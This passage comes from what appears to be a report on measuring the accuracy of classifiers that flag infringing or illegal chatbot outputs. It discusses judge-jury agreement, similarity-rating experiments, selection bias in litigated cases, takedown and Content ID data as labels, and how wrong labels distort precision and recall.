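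However, the models' outputs already resembled the books somewhat before fine-tuning. Unless the books were in the models' original training data, this was similarity without copying, which is not infringement. A developer who set a threshold on the PSALM score would need to allow for this baseline, which could differ for each book.

Some evidence suggests that computers can judge similarity much as readers do. Scharrenberg and Sun cite an earlier tool, AIStorySimilarity, whose scores for plot and character correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. But the readers rated how alike the stories were, not whether one had taken protected expression from the other. They might reasonably give a high rating to two tales about orphans who go to sea, even if the tales share nothing that copyright protects.

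Scharrenberg and Sun accept that legal experts still need to check how PSALM's scores relate to infringement. For that check, copyright lawyers would have to judge which outputs infringe under the same vague standard that made a similarity score attractive.

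## How consistently judges and juries decide

When a positive label means that a court would hold an output unlawful, it is a forecast, and how consistently courts decide limits its accuracy. If every US jury would find that the mapmaker story infringes, a well-informed lawyer could label it correctly every time. If only six juries in ten would, the best available label would still be wrong for the other four.

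Researchers have looked for inconsistency in three ways, but only comparisons of different deciders on the same case measure it directly.

| What researchers compare | Example | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different deciders on the same case | A judge reports how she would have decided a jury trial | How often the two disagree |
| Similar groups, one of which learns an irrelevant fact | Only half of the raters hear that an artist copied | Whether the fact shifts their judgments |
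| The outcomes of different cases | Plaintiffs win about half of copyright rulings | Which features go along with winning |

### Judge and jury in the same trial

The classic comparison is *The American Jury* (1966). Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked US judges who had presided over some 3,500 criminal jury trials what verdict they would have given themselves. According to *Jury Research in America*, judge and jury agreed in 75% of cases. That figure treats every hung jury, meaning one whose members could not settle on a verdict, as a disagreement. Counting each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction raises agreement to 78%:

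| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would convict | 19% | 64% |

Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree about 61% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa for their decisions is only about 0.43. The three annotators who applied UK law to hateful tweets had the same average kappa, although kappas from such different cases are not strictly comparable.

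If the jury's verdict were the reference label for guilt and the judge were the classifier, the judge would have a recall of 96% (64/67), a precision of 77% (64/83) and a specificity of only 42% (14/33). With the roles reversed, the jury would have a precision of 96% and a recall of 77%. Even a trained lawyer who sat through the whole trial would look like a mediocre classifier on some measures, and which measures depends on whose verdict supplies the label.

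Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of the study with trials held almost 50 years later and found essentially the same rate of agreement. They also had judges and jurors rate the strength of the evidence. Judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of middling strength, whether judges or jurors rated it.

These results don't mean that a quarter of verdicts are wrong. A judge may know about a confession or a criminal record that the rules of evidence kept from the jury. The judge's answer was also hypothetical and had no effect on the defendant. Two verdicts on the same trial can help estimate how often juries are mistaken, but only with further assumptions.

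*Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) points out that the constitutional right to a jury rests partly on the idea that jurors may reach a different verdict from a judge. When the two disagree, the jury is usually more lenient, which accounts for 19 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement above. Kalven and Zeisel attributed this to close evidence, which they said "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. Jurors may also require stronger proof to convict, which would produce the same pattern in cases of middling strength.

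Most of this evidence is about criminal trials, while copyright and defamation disputes in the US are nearly all civil. Kalven reported a similar rate of agreement for civil trials in *The Dignity of the Civil Jury* (1964), but most of those trials were about personal injuries. Juries' leniency toward criminal defendants probably doesn't carry over to civil cases. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a novelist suing over the mapmaker story would usually need to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. Jurors might also sympathize with the novelist rather than the defendant.

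### Whether two juries would agree

A judge's opinion of a case also cannot show what a second jury would have decided. Researchers could study this by showing the same trial to several mock juries. Without such an experiment, a rough calculation gives some idea of how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

*Jury Research in America* reports that most jurors do not change their minds in the jury room, and that the majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of cases. Suppose, to simplify, that it always wins and that a tied vote goes either way with equal probability. If a court draws 12 jurors at random from the public, the results are as follows:

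| Share of the public who find two works substantially similar | Chance that a jury does | Chance that two juries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 37% |
| 70% | 92% | 14% |
| 80% | 99% | 2% |

Juries would be very consistent about works on which four in five people agree, and inconsistent when opinion is almost evenly split. Verdicts would vary even if every juror were careful and always gave the same answer, because different juries would include people with different opinions.

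Small shifts in opinion can also have large effects in this calculation. If some irrelevant fact raised the share of people who see substantial similarity from 60% to 70%, the novelist's chance of winning this point would rise from 75% to 92%. Real juries are less predictable, since lawyers can reject some jurors and a persuasive minority sometimes prevails.

### Two readings of the same record

In the tattoo case, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, the jurors found that the two works did not share a similar concept and feel, while Judge Johnstone thought the similarity was obvious. This is a single example, and the jurors and the judge were not answering quite the same question. The jurors had to return a verdict, while Johnstone was explaining why he disliked a test he had to apply.

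Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw, who also sat on the case, objected that the intrinsic test protects the public's "spontaneous" impression instead of creators' works. Both judges wanted a more objective standard that appeals courts could review, according to Morgan Lewis.

The Ninth Circuit may change its copyright test. In June 2026 it vacated the January opinion that had upheld the verdict in Sedlik's case, after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. At the hearing in late September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to stop using the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*.

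If the judges agree, labelers in the western states would no longer have to guess how a group of laypeople would react to a story. Labels based on such guesses could become outdated, and a classifier's precision could change suddenly even though its outputs stayed the same. Some disagreement would probably remain, because lawyers could still argue over the mapmaker's moving islands under the extrinsic test.

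A well-known example from defamation law is *Bose v. Consumers Union*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. A magazine had written that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room" when played through a Bose loudspeaker. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. The engineer who had tested them said he had meant this, but the judge did not believe him and concluded that the magazine had published a false statement with actual malice.

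The appeal court read the same record and found no actual malice. The Supreme Court agreed and held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence of actual malice is strong enough. Bose had sued over criticism of a product, but the same rule applies when a public figure sues for defamation.

Appeal judges therefore have much more freedom to overturn a finding of actual malice than a jury's finding of no intrinsic similarity, so reversal rates are a poor measure of how inconsistent courts are. A high rate for libel verdicts could mean that juries often misjudge the evidence, or that appeal judges give extra weight to free speech, as the Supreme Court has told them to. Copyright verdicts could have a low rate simply because appeal judges can't overturn a verdict just because they disagree with it. Reversal rates also leave out every case that nobody appealed.

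The rulings in Walters' and Starbuck's cases are even harder to compare. Walters' court had seen the evidence, while Starbuck's case had barely begun, and the two men sued under the laws of different states. The two judges might have ruled the same way if given the same case.

### How irrelevant facts change similarity ratings

Copyright law asks jurors to keep two questions apart. They first decide whether the defendant copied, and may hear about how both works were created. They must then decide whether the works are substantially similar by comparing only the works themselves. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can keep these questions apart.

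In their first experiment, 152 people recruited online rated eight pairs of images for similarity from 1 to 7. The researchers told half of them that the creator of the second image had copied the first, and the other half that the creator had not known about the first image. They told everyone to base their answers entirely on the works. The average rating was 4.61 among those who heard about copying and 4.28 among the rest, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009).

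The effect differed a lot between pairs:

| Pair | Told of copying | Told of no copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug 3 | 4.20 | 3.51 | +0.69 |
| Rug 2 | 4.65 | 4.08 | +0.57 |
| Father | 5.03 | 4.69 | +0.34 |
| Accordion | 4.43 | 4.10 | +0.33 |
| Pen Grid | 4.71 | 4.45 | +0.26 |
| Rug 1 | 4.15 | 3.92 | +0.23 |
| New Yorker | 3.85 | 3.64 | +0.21 |
| American Gothic | 4.83 | 4.84 | −0.01 |

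Only the second and third pairs of rugs showed a statistically significant difference on their own. Without those two, the overall effect was weaker and might have been due to chance (p = 0.068). If a developer had set the cutoff for labels at the midpoint of 4, the information would have moved the average across it, and so changed the label, for only two of the eight pairs, Rug 1 and Rug 3.

The second experiment was closer to a trial. Participants learned that a court would hold the copier liable only if the works were substantially similar, and then rated the similarity of a photograph and a copy of it from 1 to 10. Some read that the photographer had spent about two months preparing the shot, and others read that the preparation had taken about ten minutes. US copyright law does not reward effort, so the preparation time should not have affected the ratings.

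| | Ten minutes | Two months |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Rated 5 or lower | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| Rated 9 or 10 | 20.1% | 28.7% |

Other participants read that sales of the original had either fallen by more than 60% since the copy appeared or stayed the same. The sales information had no effect on the ratings. Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to the unfairness of copying someone's hard work, not to the financial harm.

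The result on effort is tentative. After a first round of data showed no effect for sales, the researchers dropped that question and spent their remaining budget on the question about effort. Adding participants after seeing early results makes a false positive more likely, and the p-value was 0.03, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Unlike jurors, the participants spent two minutes on the task, rated similarity without saying whether it was "substantial", and never discussed the images with anyone. Jurors take more care, but they also hear much more about the plaintiff from lawyers trying to win their sympathy.

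These experiments compared different groups of people, so they show that an irrelevant fact can bias ratings, but they don't show that any one person is inconsistent. Bias and inconsistency affect labels differently. If every juror heard about the copying and reacted the same way, verdicts would be consistent but biased toward plaintiffs. Verdicts become inconsistent when one jury hears about the photographer's two months of work and another does not.

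Balganesh and colleagues compare their first result to what the law professor Barton Beebe calls "stampeding" in trademark cases, in which a court's decision on one factor leads it to decide the others the same way. Labelers who know that the novel was in the chatbot's training data, which bears only on copying, may likewise see more similarity than they otherwise would. A developer could avoid this by having one group compare the texts and another examine the evidence of copying.

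The article itself led to a copyright dispute. The *Iowa Law Review* refused to print all of the images because its lawyers feared an infringement claim. The three professors wrote in a footnote that they "vehemently disagree" and that fair use clearly allowed it. Both sides knew which images were involved and how the article would use them.

### Lay listeners and changed arrangements

Disputes over songs raise a similar problem. A song's composition and its recording have separate copyrights, so a jury in a dispute over the composition should ignore features that belong only to the recording. In 2011, Jamie Lund tested whether listeners do this, using melodies from two real lawsuits, one against Mariah Carey. She gave listeners instructions adapted from those real juries receive and asked whether one song infringed the other.

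Lund changed the tempo, key or instruments but kept the melodies the same. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) reports that her listeners judged the same pair of melodies very differently depending on the arrangement. Lund concluded that playing a recording makes jurors more likely to compare the wrong things. Her experiment covered only two cases and did not use the full original recordings, so it cannot show how large the effect is in a typical trial.

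A court's choice of what to play for jurors can therefore affect the verdict. In the case over "Blurred Lines", a 2013 song by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, the parties disagreed about whether jurors should hear Marvin Gaye's full recording of "Got to Give It Up" or only a performance of the sheet music he had registered. Text has fewer such complications, but its presentation could still influence labelers. A labeler might think the mapmaker story was more like the novel if she saw the three matching sentences highlighted side by side than if she had to find them in two complete texts.

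### Forty music cases

Yuan and colleagues compared listeners and computer programs with the outcomes of 40 music disputes from 1915 to 2018. Thirty disputes were from the US and the rest from Japan, China, Taiwan, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The outcome was infringement in 18 and no infringement in 22. Twenty-eight people heard excerpts of the original recordings. Another 23 heard the melodies on a computer piano and, separately, read the lyrics. All rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether the later song infringed.

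On average, the listeners' yes-or-no answers matched the outcome 57.9% of the time for recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics. Someone who always answered "no" would have matched it 55% of the time. The listeners leaned towards "no", apparently because they set a higher bar for infringement than the courts did.

The listeners' similarity ratings were more informative. Yuan and colleagues looked for the cutoff on the average rating that best separated the two groups of cases, and with full recordings that cutoff matched up to 83% of the outcomes. The listeners ranked pairs of songs fairly well but drew the line between lawful and unlawful in a different place from the courts. A classifier can have the same problem, and moving its threshold may then fix much of what looks like poor accuracy.

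One of the computer programs counts matching notes. It moves both melodies into the same key, ignores rhythm, lines up the notes and calculates

similarity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

With a cutoff of 44.6%, the program matched 30 of the 40 outcomes:

| | Infringement | No infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the song | 14 | 6 |
| Program does not flag it | 4 | 16 |

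The program has a precision of 70% and a recall of 78% against these labels. A second program, which compares the overall sound of two recordings, matched 27 outcomes.

In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, McBrearty (2023) answers "No. Not yet." to some headlines that took such results to mean they are. Comparing 75% with 58% is unfair to the listeners, because the researchers chose the program's cutoff after seeing the outcomes, while the listeners had to choose their own. When the researchers fitted cutoffs for both, the listeners did better than the program. The accuracy figures with fitted cutoffs are probably too high for new cases, since the researchers fitted and tested the cutoffs on the same 40 disputes.

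It is tempting to treat the mismatches as errors by the listeners or by the courts, but many have another explanation. The courts knew things that the listeners did not:

| Dispute | What the songs sound like | Outcome | Likely reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selle v. Gibb*, over the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" | Remarkably similar melodies | No infringement | The Bee Gees had almost certainly never heard the other song |
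| *Vargas v. Pfizer*, over an advertisement | Nearly identical drum patterns | No infringement | The patterns were common, so the advertiser's musicians could have come up with them independently |
| *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs*, over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" | Listeners rated them below 2 out of 5, but over half the notes match | Infringement | The judge focused on the melody and thought Harrison had copied it subconsciously |

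The first two disputes should be labeled positive for similarity and negative for infringement. A developer who used court outcomes to test a similarity detector would count its correct detections in these disputes as false positives.

"Blurred Lines" is the best candidate for an unreliable label. The jury found infringement and the appeal court let the verdict stand, but one of the three appeal judges dissented. She thought the Gaye family's expert had picked out brief snippets that copyright did not protect. The phrase the expert considered most telling shares 45% of its notes with its counterpart, about what two random melodies in the same scale might share. Courts later threw out a jury verdict against Katy Perry that had relied on a similar combination of common elements. Yuan and colleagues note that the appeal court found the Gaye verdict legally valid without deciding whether it was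 correct.

One of the 40 "court decisions" was a settlement in a Japanese dispute over two identical melodies. The songwriter's publisher had admitted infringement and dismissed him. The label, which is based on that admission, is almost certainly right. Disputes this clear rarely reach a judgment, so a study like this is left with mostly harder ones.

The study cannot show how consistent courts are, because no second court heard any of the cases. Most of its listeners were Chinese speakers without much musical training, and their impressions may differ from those of an American jury. Still, musicians and non-musicians did about equally well, and agreement with the courts varied much more from case to case than from listener to listener, which suggests that the difficulty of predicting a decision came mostly from the dispute itself.

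### A thousand opinions on substantial similarity

Written opinions offer far more data than experiments. Asay's *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (2022) analyzed a random sample of 1,005 US opinions from 1978 to 2020, about a third of those available, and recorded which tests each court used and which party won at each step.

| Step | Plaintiffs win |
|---|---|
| Did the defendant copy? | 76% |
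| Did the defendant take too much protected expression? | 49% |

The outcome of the second question matched the overall outcome in more than 96% of the opinions. The vaguest step in copyright law is therefore also the most important one for predicting what a court would hold. Asay left fair use out of his study, so a defendant who lost on both questions could still have won the case.

Courts had no standard way of answering the second question. The most common test, based on how an "ordinary observer" would react, appeared in only 28% of the opinions that decided the question. The Ninth Circuit's combination of extrinsic and intrinsic tests appeared in 24%, and nearly as many opinions used no identifiable test. About 65% of the opinions that applied a test used at least two, and some used seven or eight.

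Courts may disagree less than this variety of tests suggests. Asay's team counted "ordinary observer" and "ordinary reasonable person" as separate tests, although many judges probably mean the same thing by both. Courts could also use different tests and reach the same results. It is more worrying that jurors may get little help from any of the tests. When Balganesh and colleagues wrote in 2014, no federal appeals court offered trial judges model instructions on substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit had once published some but withdrew them as unhelpful because the facts of each case differ so much.

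A plaintiff win rate of 49% does not show whether courts decide consistently or at random. Suppose that plaintiffs have an overwhelming case in 49 of 100 disputes and a hopeless one in the other 51. Every judge would decide each dispute the same way, and plaintiffs would win 49% of them. If judges tossed coins instead, plaintiffs would still win about half.

The strongest pattern Asay found is similarly ambiguous. Courts often discuss limits on copyright, such as the rule that nobody owns an idea. Defendants won on the second question in about 68% of the opinions that mentioned at least one such limit, and plaintiffs won in about 67% of those that mentioned none. Asay accepts two possible explanations. Judges who remember the limits may be stricter with plaintiffs, which would mean the result depends on the judge. Or judges may mention the limits mainly when a plaintiff is trying to claim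 an idea, and the difference would then come from the facts of the case.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the same dispute to several judges and see whether those who raised the limits decided differently. A developer could run a smaller version of this test on chatbot outputs by showing the mapmaker story and the novel to ten mock juries, with the same instructions and the same facts about copying. The split in their verdicts would directly measure how predictable a jury's answer is. Ten verdicts would give only a rough estimate, but the developer would still learn more about this story from them than from any number of court opinions about other people's songs and photographs.

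## Why decided cases and complaints are skewed test data

Court rulings can give a test set authoritative labels, because judges and juries hear both sides and see evidence that labelers lack. But hardly any chatbot outputs lead to a lawsuit, and the ones that do are unusual, so a classifier's accuracy on them may be very different from its accuracy on ordinary outputs. Complaints, such as requests to remove copied material, are much more common but have their own biases.

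### Why close disputes reach a judge

Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes people take to court are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. A point on the line marks the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of that point and the defendant wins every case on the other, so each dispute has a correct answer.

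Both sides know the standard, but they can only estimate where their own dispute lies. Their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. Each side converts its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win, and they go to trial only if

plaintiff's probability − defendant's probability > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / damages

where the costs are those of both sides together.

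Suppose the novelist sues the chatbot's developer for $100,000 over the mapmaker story. A trial would cost each side $10,000 and settling would be free, so they go to trial if she puts her chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the developer does. The novelist thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, which gives her a 50% chance of winning. The developer's estimate is one standard deviation lower, which gives her 16%. She expects $50,000 from a trial, minus her costs, so she won't accept less than $40,000. The developer expects to lose $16,000 plus its costs, so it won't pay more than $26,000, and they go to trial.

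Now suppose the chatbot had copied two pages of the novel word for word. The novelist's estimate is three standard deviations above the standard and the developer's is two above it, so they are still one apart. She puts her chance of winning at 99.9%, and the developer puts it at 97.7%. She would accept about $90,000 and the developer would pay up to about $108,000, so they settle. The same gap leads to a trial only when the case is close.

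### Whether plaintiffs win half the time

As both sides get better at estimating, only disputes very near the standard go to trial. About half of these fall on each side, so plaintiffs should win about 50% of trials. Priest and Klein expected this "regardless of the substantive standard of law". If Congress made copyright stricter, people would settle the clear cases under the new standard, and plaintiffs would still win about half of the cases that went to trial.

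The prediction holds only if both sides estimate very accurately, have the same amount at stake, and settle whenever some amount would suit them both. An AI company that fears a precedent has more to lose than one novelist has to gain, so under the model, plaintiffs' win rate would be below 50%.

Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reviews four decades of evidence. Nearly all the studies find that plaintiffs' win rate differs from 50%, although one found that it comes close when few cases go to trial. Roughly two-thirds of US cases settle, not the 99% that Priest and Klein inferred from a 1% trial rate, because judges decide many cases without a trial, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Plaintiffs won 49% of the time in the copyright opinions Asay studied, which fits the prediction but may be a coincidence.

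Other models assume that one side knows more than the other. A developer may know that the novel was in its training data, while the novelist can only guess. If she offers to settle, a developer with a weak defense will accept and one with a strong defense may refuse. Trials will then include a disproportionate share of cases that plaintiffs lose, whether or not those cases are close. Klerman and Lee cite a medical malpractice study that fits this pattern. Experts reviewed claim files and found that 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one.

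The main contrary evidence comes from New York. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements and court awards there had very similar averages and spreads. Selection may therefore be weak in some kinds of dispute, but the paper also shows that models with strong selection can produce the same data.

Priest and Klein thought selection was so strong that one could infer nothing about the law from win rates. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that selection is only partial, so a change in the law can still shift the win rate. In employment discrimination, for example, plaintiffs win less often during recessions, when people with weaker claims are probably more likely to sue. Gelbach (2016) calls Klerman and Lee's view "unduly optimistic". If Klerman and Lee are right, a jump in plaintiffs'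 copyright wins after a major ruling would be a reason to recheck old labels, but a developer could not use it to estimate what share of chatbot outputs infringe.

### How the mix of cases changes a score

For test data, the 50% prediction matters less than the share of borderline cases. Suppose classifier A is 98% accurate on clear outputs and 60% accurate on borderline ones. If 5% of ordinary outputs are borderline, its accuracy on them is

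0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

If 80% of the outputs in a test set built from court rulings are borderline, its accuracy there is

0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 60% = 67.6%

The classifier is the same in both cases. The choice of test set can also reverse a comparison, as with a classifier B that does worse on clear outputs and better on borderline ones:

| | Clear outputs | Borderline outputs | Ordinary mix | Court mix |
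|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 67.6% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 70% | 89.0% | 74.0% |

A developer who relied on court rulings would choose B, which makes almost three times as many mistakes on ordinary outputs.

Court rulings can make precision look too high, however, because precision rises with the share of infringing examples and plaintiffs win many of the rulings. A classifier with 80% recall and 96% specificity would have about 95% precision if plaintiffs won half the rulings in the test set, but only about 17% on ordinary outputs if 1% of them infringed. In practice, specificity would probably be lower on the rulings, because many of the cases plaintiffs lost were close calls.

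Reporting accuracy separately for clear and borderline outputs would help, because a developer could then weight the two figures by how common each kind is in ordinary use. To estimate those shares, the developer would still need a random sample of ordinary outputs, like the chatbot logs that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over.

### Copyright takedown notices

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service can avoid liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice to get the material restored. Removing everything that draws a complaint is legally safer for the service than examining each claim, so a removal may mean only that somebody complained.

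Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them about Google's web search. They and a team of graduate law researchers reviewed the sample by hand and found nearly 30% of the requests to be of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted material that did not match the work allegedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use.

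The 30% is not an error rate, because a request that describes the copied work badly may still point to a pirated film, and a fair use question may be resolved in the copyright owner's favor. The mismatched requests, though, are closer to label errors.

Requests about Google's image search were worse, with about seven in ten questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests. When Urban and colleagues excluded hers, 36.8% of the rest were questionable, so one prolific complainer can change the apparent quality of a dataset.

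Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that these figures describe notices sent mostly to Google, not takedown notices in general. Google helped fund the study, but Urban and colleagues state that it neither directed their work nor reviewed the results before publication. The objection about scope is fair, and it also applies to using such notices as labels for chatbot outputs. More than two-thirds of the web search requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where people look for complete films and albums. A test set made from these requests would have too few borderline items, whereas one made from court rulings would have too many. It would also contain only alleged infringements, so it could not measure specificity.

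The number of requests has grown enormously since the study. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion in 2025, many of them for pages Google had never indexed.

### YouTube's undisputed claims

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track it or take its advertising revenue. The figures for 2025 come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*:

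| Stage | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won after losing a dispute | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage, where the owner must sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Share of those that led to a lawsuit | Under 1% |

At most 106 claims led to a lawsuit, or about one in 24 million.

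It is tempting to count every undisputed claim as correct. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, so Content ID would then have a precision of 99.7%. But this assumes that everyone who receives a wrong claim disputes it and wins. If only some do, there must be many more wrong claims:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute and win | Wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 99.7% |
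| 10% | 87 million | 96.5% |
| 2% | 433 million | 82.7% |

YouTube's figures cannot show which row is closest to the truth. In the last row, 17.3% of all claims are wrong, compared with 17.0% of undisputed claims. If that row is accurate, the absence of a dispute gives a developer almost no evidence that a claim was right.

People have many reasons not to object. Copyright owners chose to collect the advertising revenue on more than 90% of Content ID claims, and an uploader whose video earns a few cents has little to gain from a dispute. When owners used YouTube's web form to have a video removed, uploaders appealed 9.9% of the time, almost 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID. This may be partly because web form requests are more often wrong, but people also have a stronger reason to respond when they lose a video.

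A successful dispute is also weak evidence that a video doesn't infringe, because no neutral person decides the question at this stage. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant has 30 days to answer and wins by upholding its own claim or requesting removal.

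In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert avoided these problems by uploading several thousand videos whose correct treatment they had worked out beforehand. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers designed the test set, so these error rates do not give Content ID's precision on ordinary uploads, but they make it hard to believe that nearly all undisputed claims are right. The researchers found the matching technology advanced and blamed the wrong flags on "copyright trolls", so many of the errors seem to concern who owns the music.

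Even a removal that survives an appeal can be wrong. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed to own the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov ignored her but dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Without that email, a dataset built from YouTube's decisions would have labeled her video an infringement, upheld on appeal twice.

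### What lawyers made of deleted comments

Removals are an equally poor guide to whether speech is illegal. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) followed 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in mid-2023, software checked for new and missing comments every eight to ten minutes. It collected 1,276,731 comments, of which 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then judged random samples of the deleted comments under their country's criminal law, including its rules on insult and defamation. Most were legal:

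| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, suggests that heavy German fines for leaving illegal content online may have led platforms to delete too much. The deletion rates only partly support this. On YouTube, 11.46% of comments disappeared in Germany and 7.23% in France, but on Facebook the rate was lower in Germany (0.58%) than in France (1.19%).

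The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page's administrator, or the commenter had deleted a comment. A commenter might delete a comment because of a typo, and a platform may remove legal comments that break its own rules, such as spam. The results therefore do not show that platforms made mistakes in up to 99.7% of cases. The labels are also uncertain, because the experts had to apply criminal law to isolated comments with little chance to investigate the facts or the writer's intent.

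If a developer labeled every deleted comment in the German Facebook sample as illegal, a classifier that flagged exactly the comments the experts considered illegal would have a measured recall of 0.3%. The experts assessed only deleted comments, so the study cannot show how many illegal ones stayed online.

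## How disputed labels change measured precision and recall

Most sets of labels would be less misleading than the deleted German comments, but even a modest share of wrong labels can distort precision and recall. We assume for now that every output has a correct label, just as Dworkin thought nearly every legal question has a correct answer. A label is then wrong if it differs from the correct one, even if a careful lawyer would defend it.

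### When labels are wrong at random

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 infringe copyright. A classifier catches 90% of the infringing outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. The labelers miss 20% of the infringing outputs and wrongly mark 5% of the lawful ones as infringing. Their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so they are no more likely to mislabel an output that the classifier got wrong than a similar one that it got right. On average, the counts are:

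| | Outputs | Flagged | Labeled positive | Flagged and labeled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Lawful | 950 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 38.4 |

True precision is 45/92.5 = 48.6%, and true recall is 45/50 = 90%. The developer sees only the bottom row and calculates a precision of 38.4/92.5 = 41.5% and a recall of 38.4/87.5 = 43.9%. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 50 infringing outputs, 40 of which have positive labels. Its measured precision would be 80% and measured recall 45.7%.

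In general, let π be the prevalence of infringement, r the classifier's true recall and f the share of lawful outputs it flags. Let a be the share of infringing outputs with positive labels, and b the share of lawful outputs with positive labels. Then:

measured precision = [πra + (1 − π)fb] / [πr + (1 − π)f]

measured recall = [πra + (1 − π)fb] / [πa + (1 − π)b]

Both formulas have the same numerator, the share of outputs that the classifier and the labelers both call infringing. That share includes outputs where both are right and outputs where both are wrong, as *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains for medical tests.

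The two kinds of wrong label have very different effects:

| Wrong labels | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 90.0% |
| Labelers miss 20% of infringing outputs | 38.9% | 90.0% |
| Labelers wrongly mark 5% of lawful outputs | 51.2% | 48.6% |
| Both | 41.5% | 43.9% |

Infringements that the labelers miss do not change measured recall, because the labelers miss the same share of the infringing outputs that the classifier flagged as of those it did not. Measured recall falls mainly because the labelers mark some lawful outputs as infringing. There are so many lawful outputs that the 5% mislabeled this way outnumber the infringing outputs that the labelers found. The classifier does not flag most of these mislabeled outputs, so they count as misses.

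Developers often treat recall as independent of prevalence, but Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that this is no longer true when labels are imperfect. With the same classifier and labelers, the scores vary as follows:

| Prevalence | True precision | Measured precision | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 90% | 16.8% |
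| 5% | 48.6% | 41.5% | 90% | 43.9% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 76.1% | 90% | 85.0% |

A developer who tested the classifier on a balanced set and then on ordinary outputs might conclude that it had stopped working, when only the share of infringing outputs had changed.

Label errors can make strict accuracy targets nearly impossible to meet. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated medical trials that required a recall of 99%. If doctors had misdiagnosed 5% of the patients, a perfect test would have a more than 99.999% chance of missing that target.

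### Choosing between classifiers and correcting their scores

Wrong labels can also change which classifier looks best. Suppose a more cautious classifier catches 60% of the infringing outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. Its true F1 is 67.0%, and the original classifier's is 63.2%. Its F1 measured against the imperfect labels is 38.5%, and the original's is 42.6%, so a developer who relied on the measured F1 would choose the original even though its true F1 is lower.

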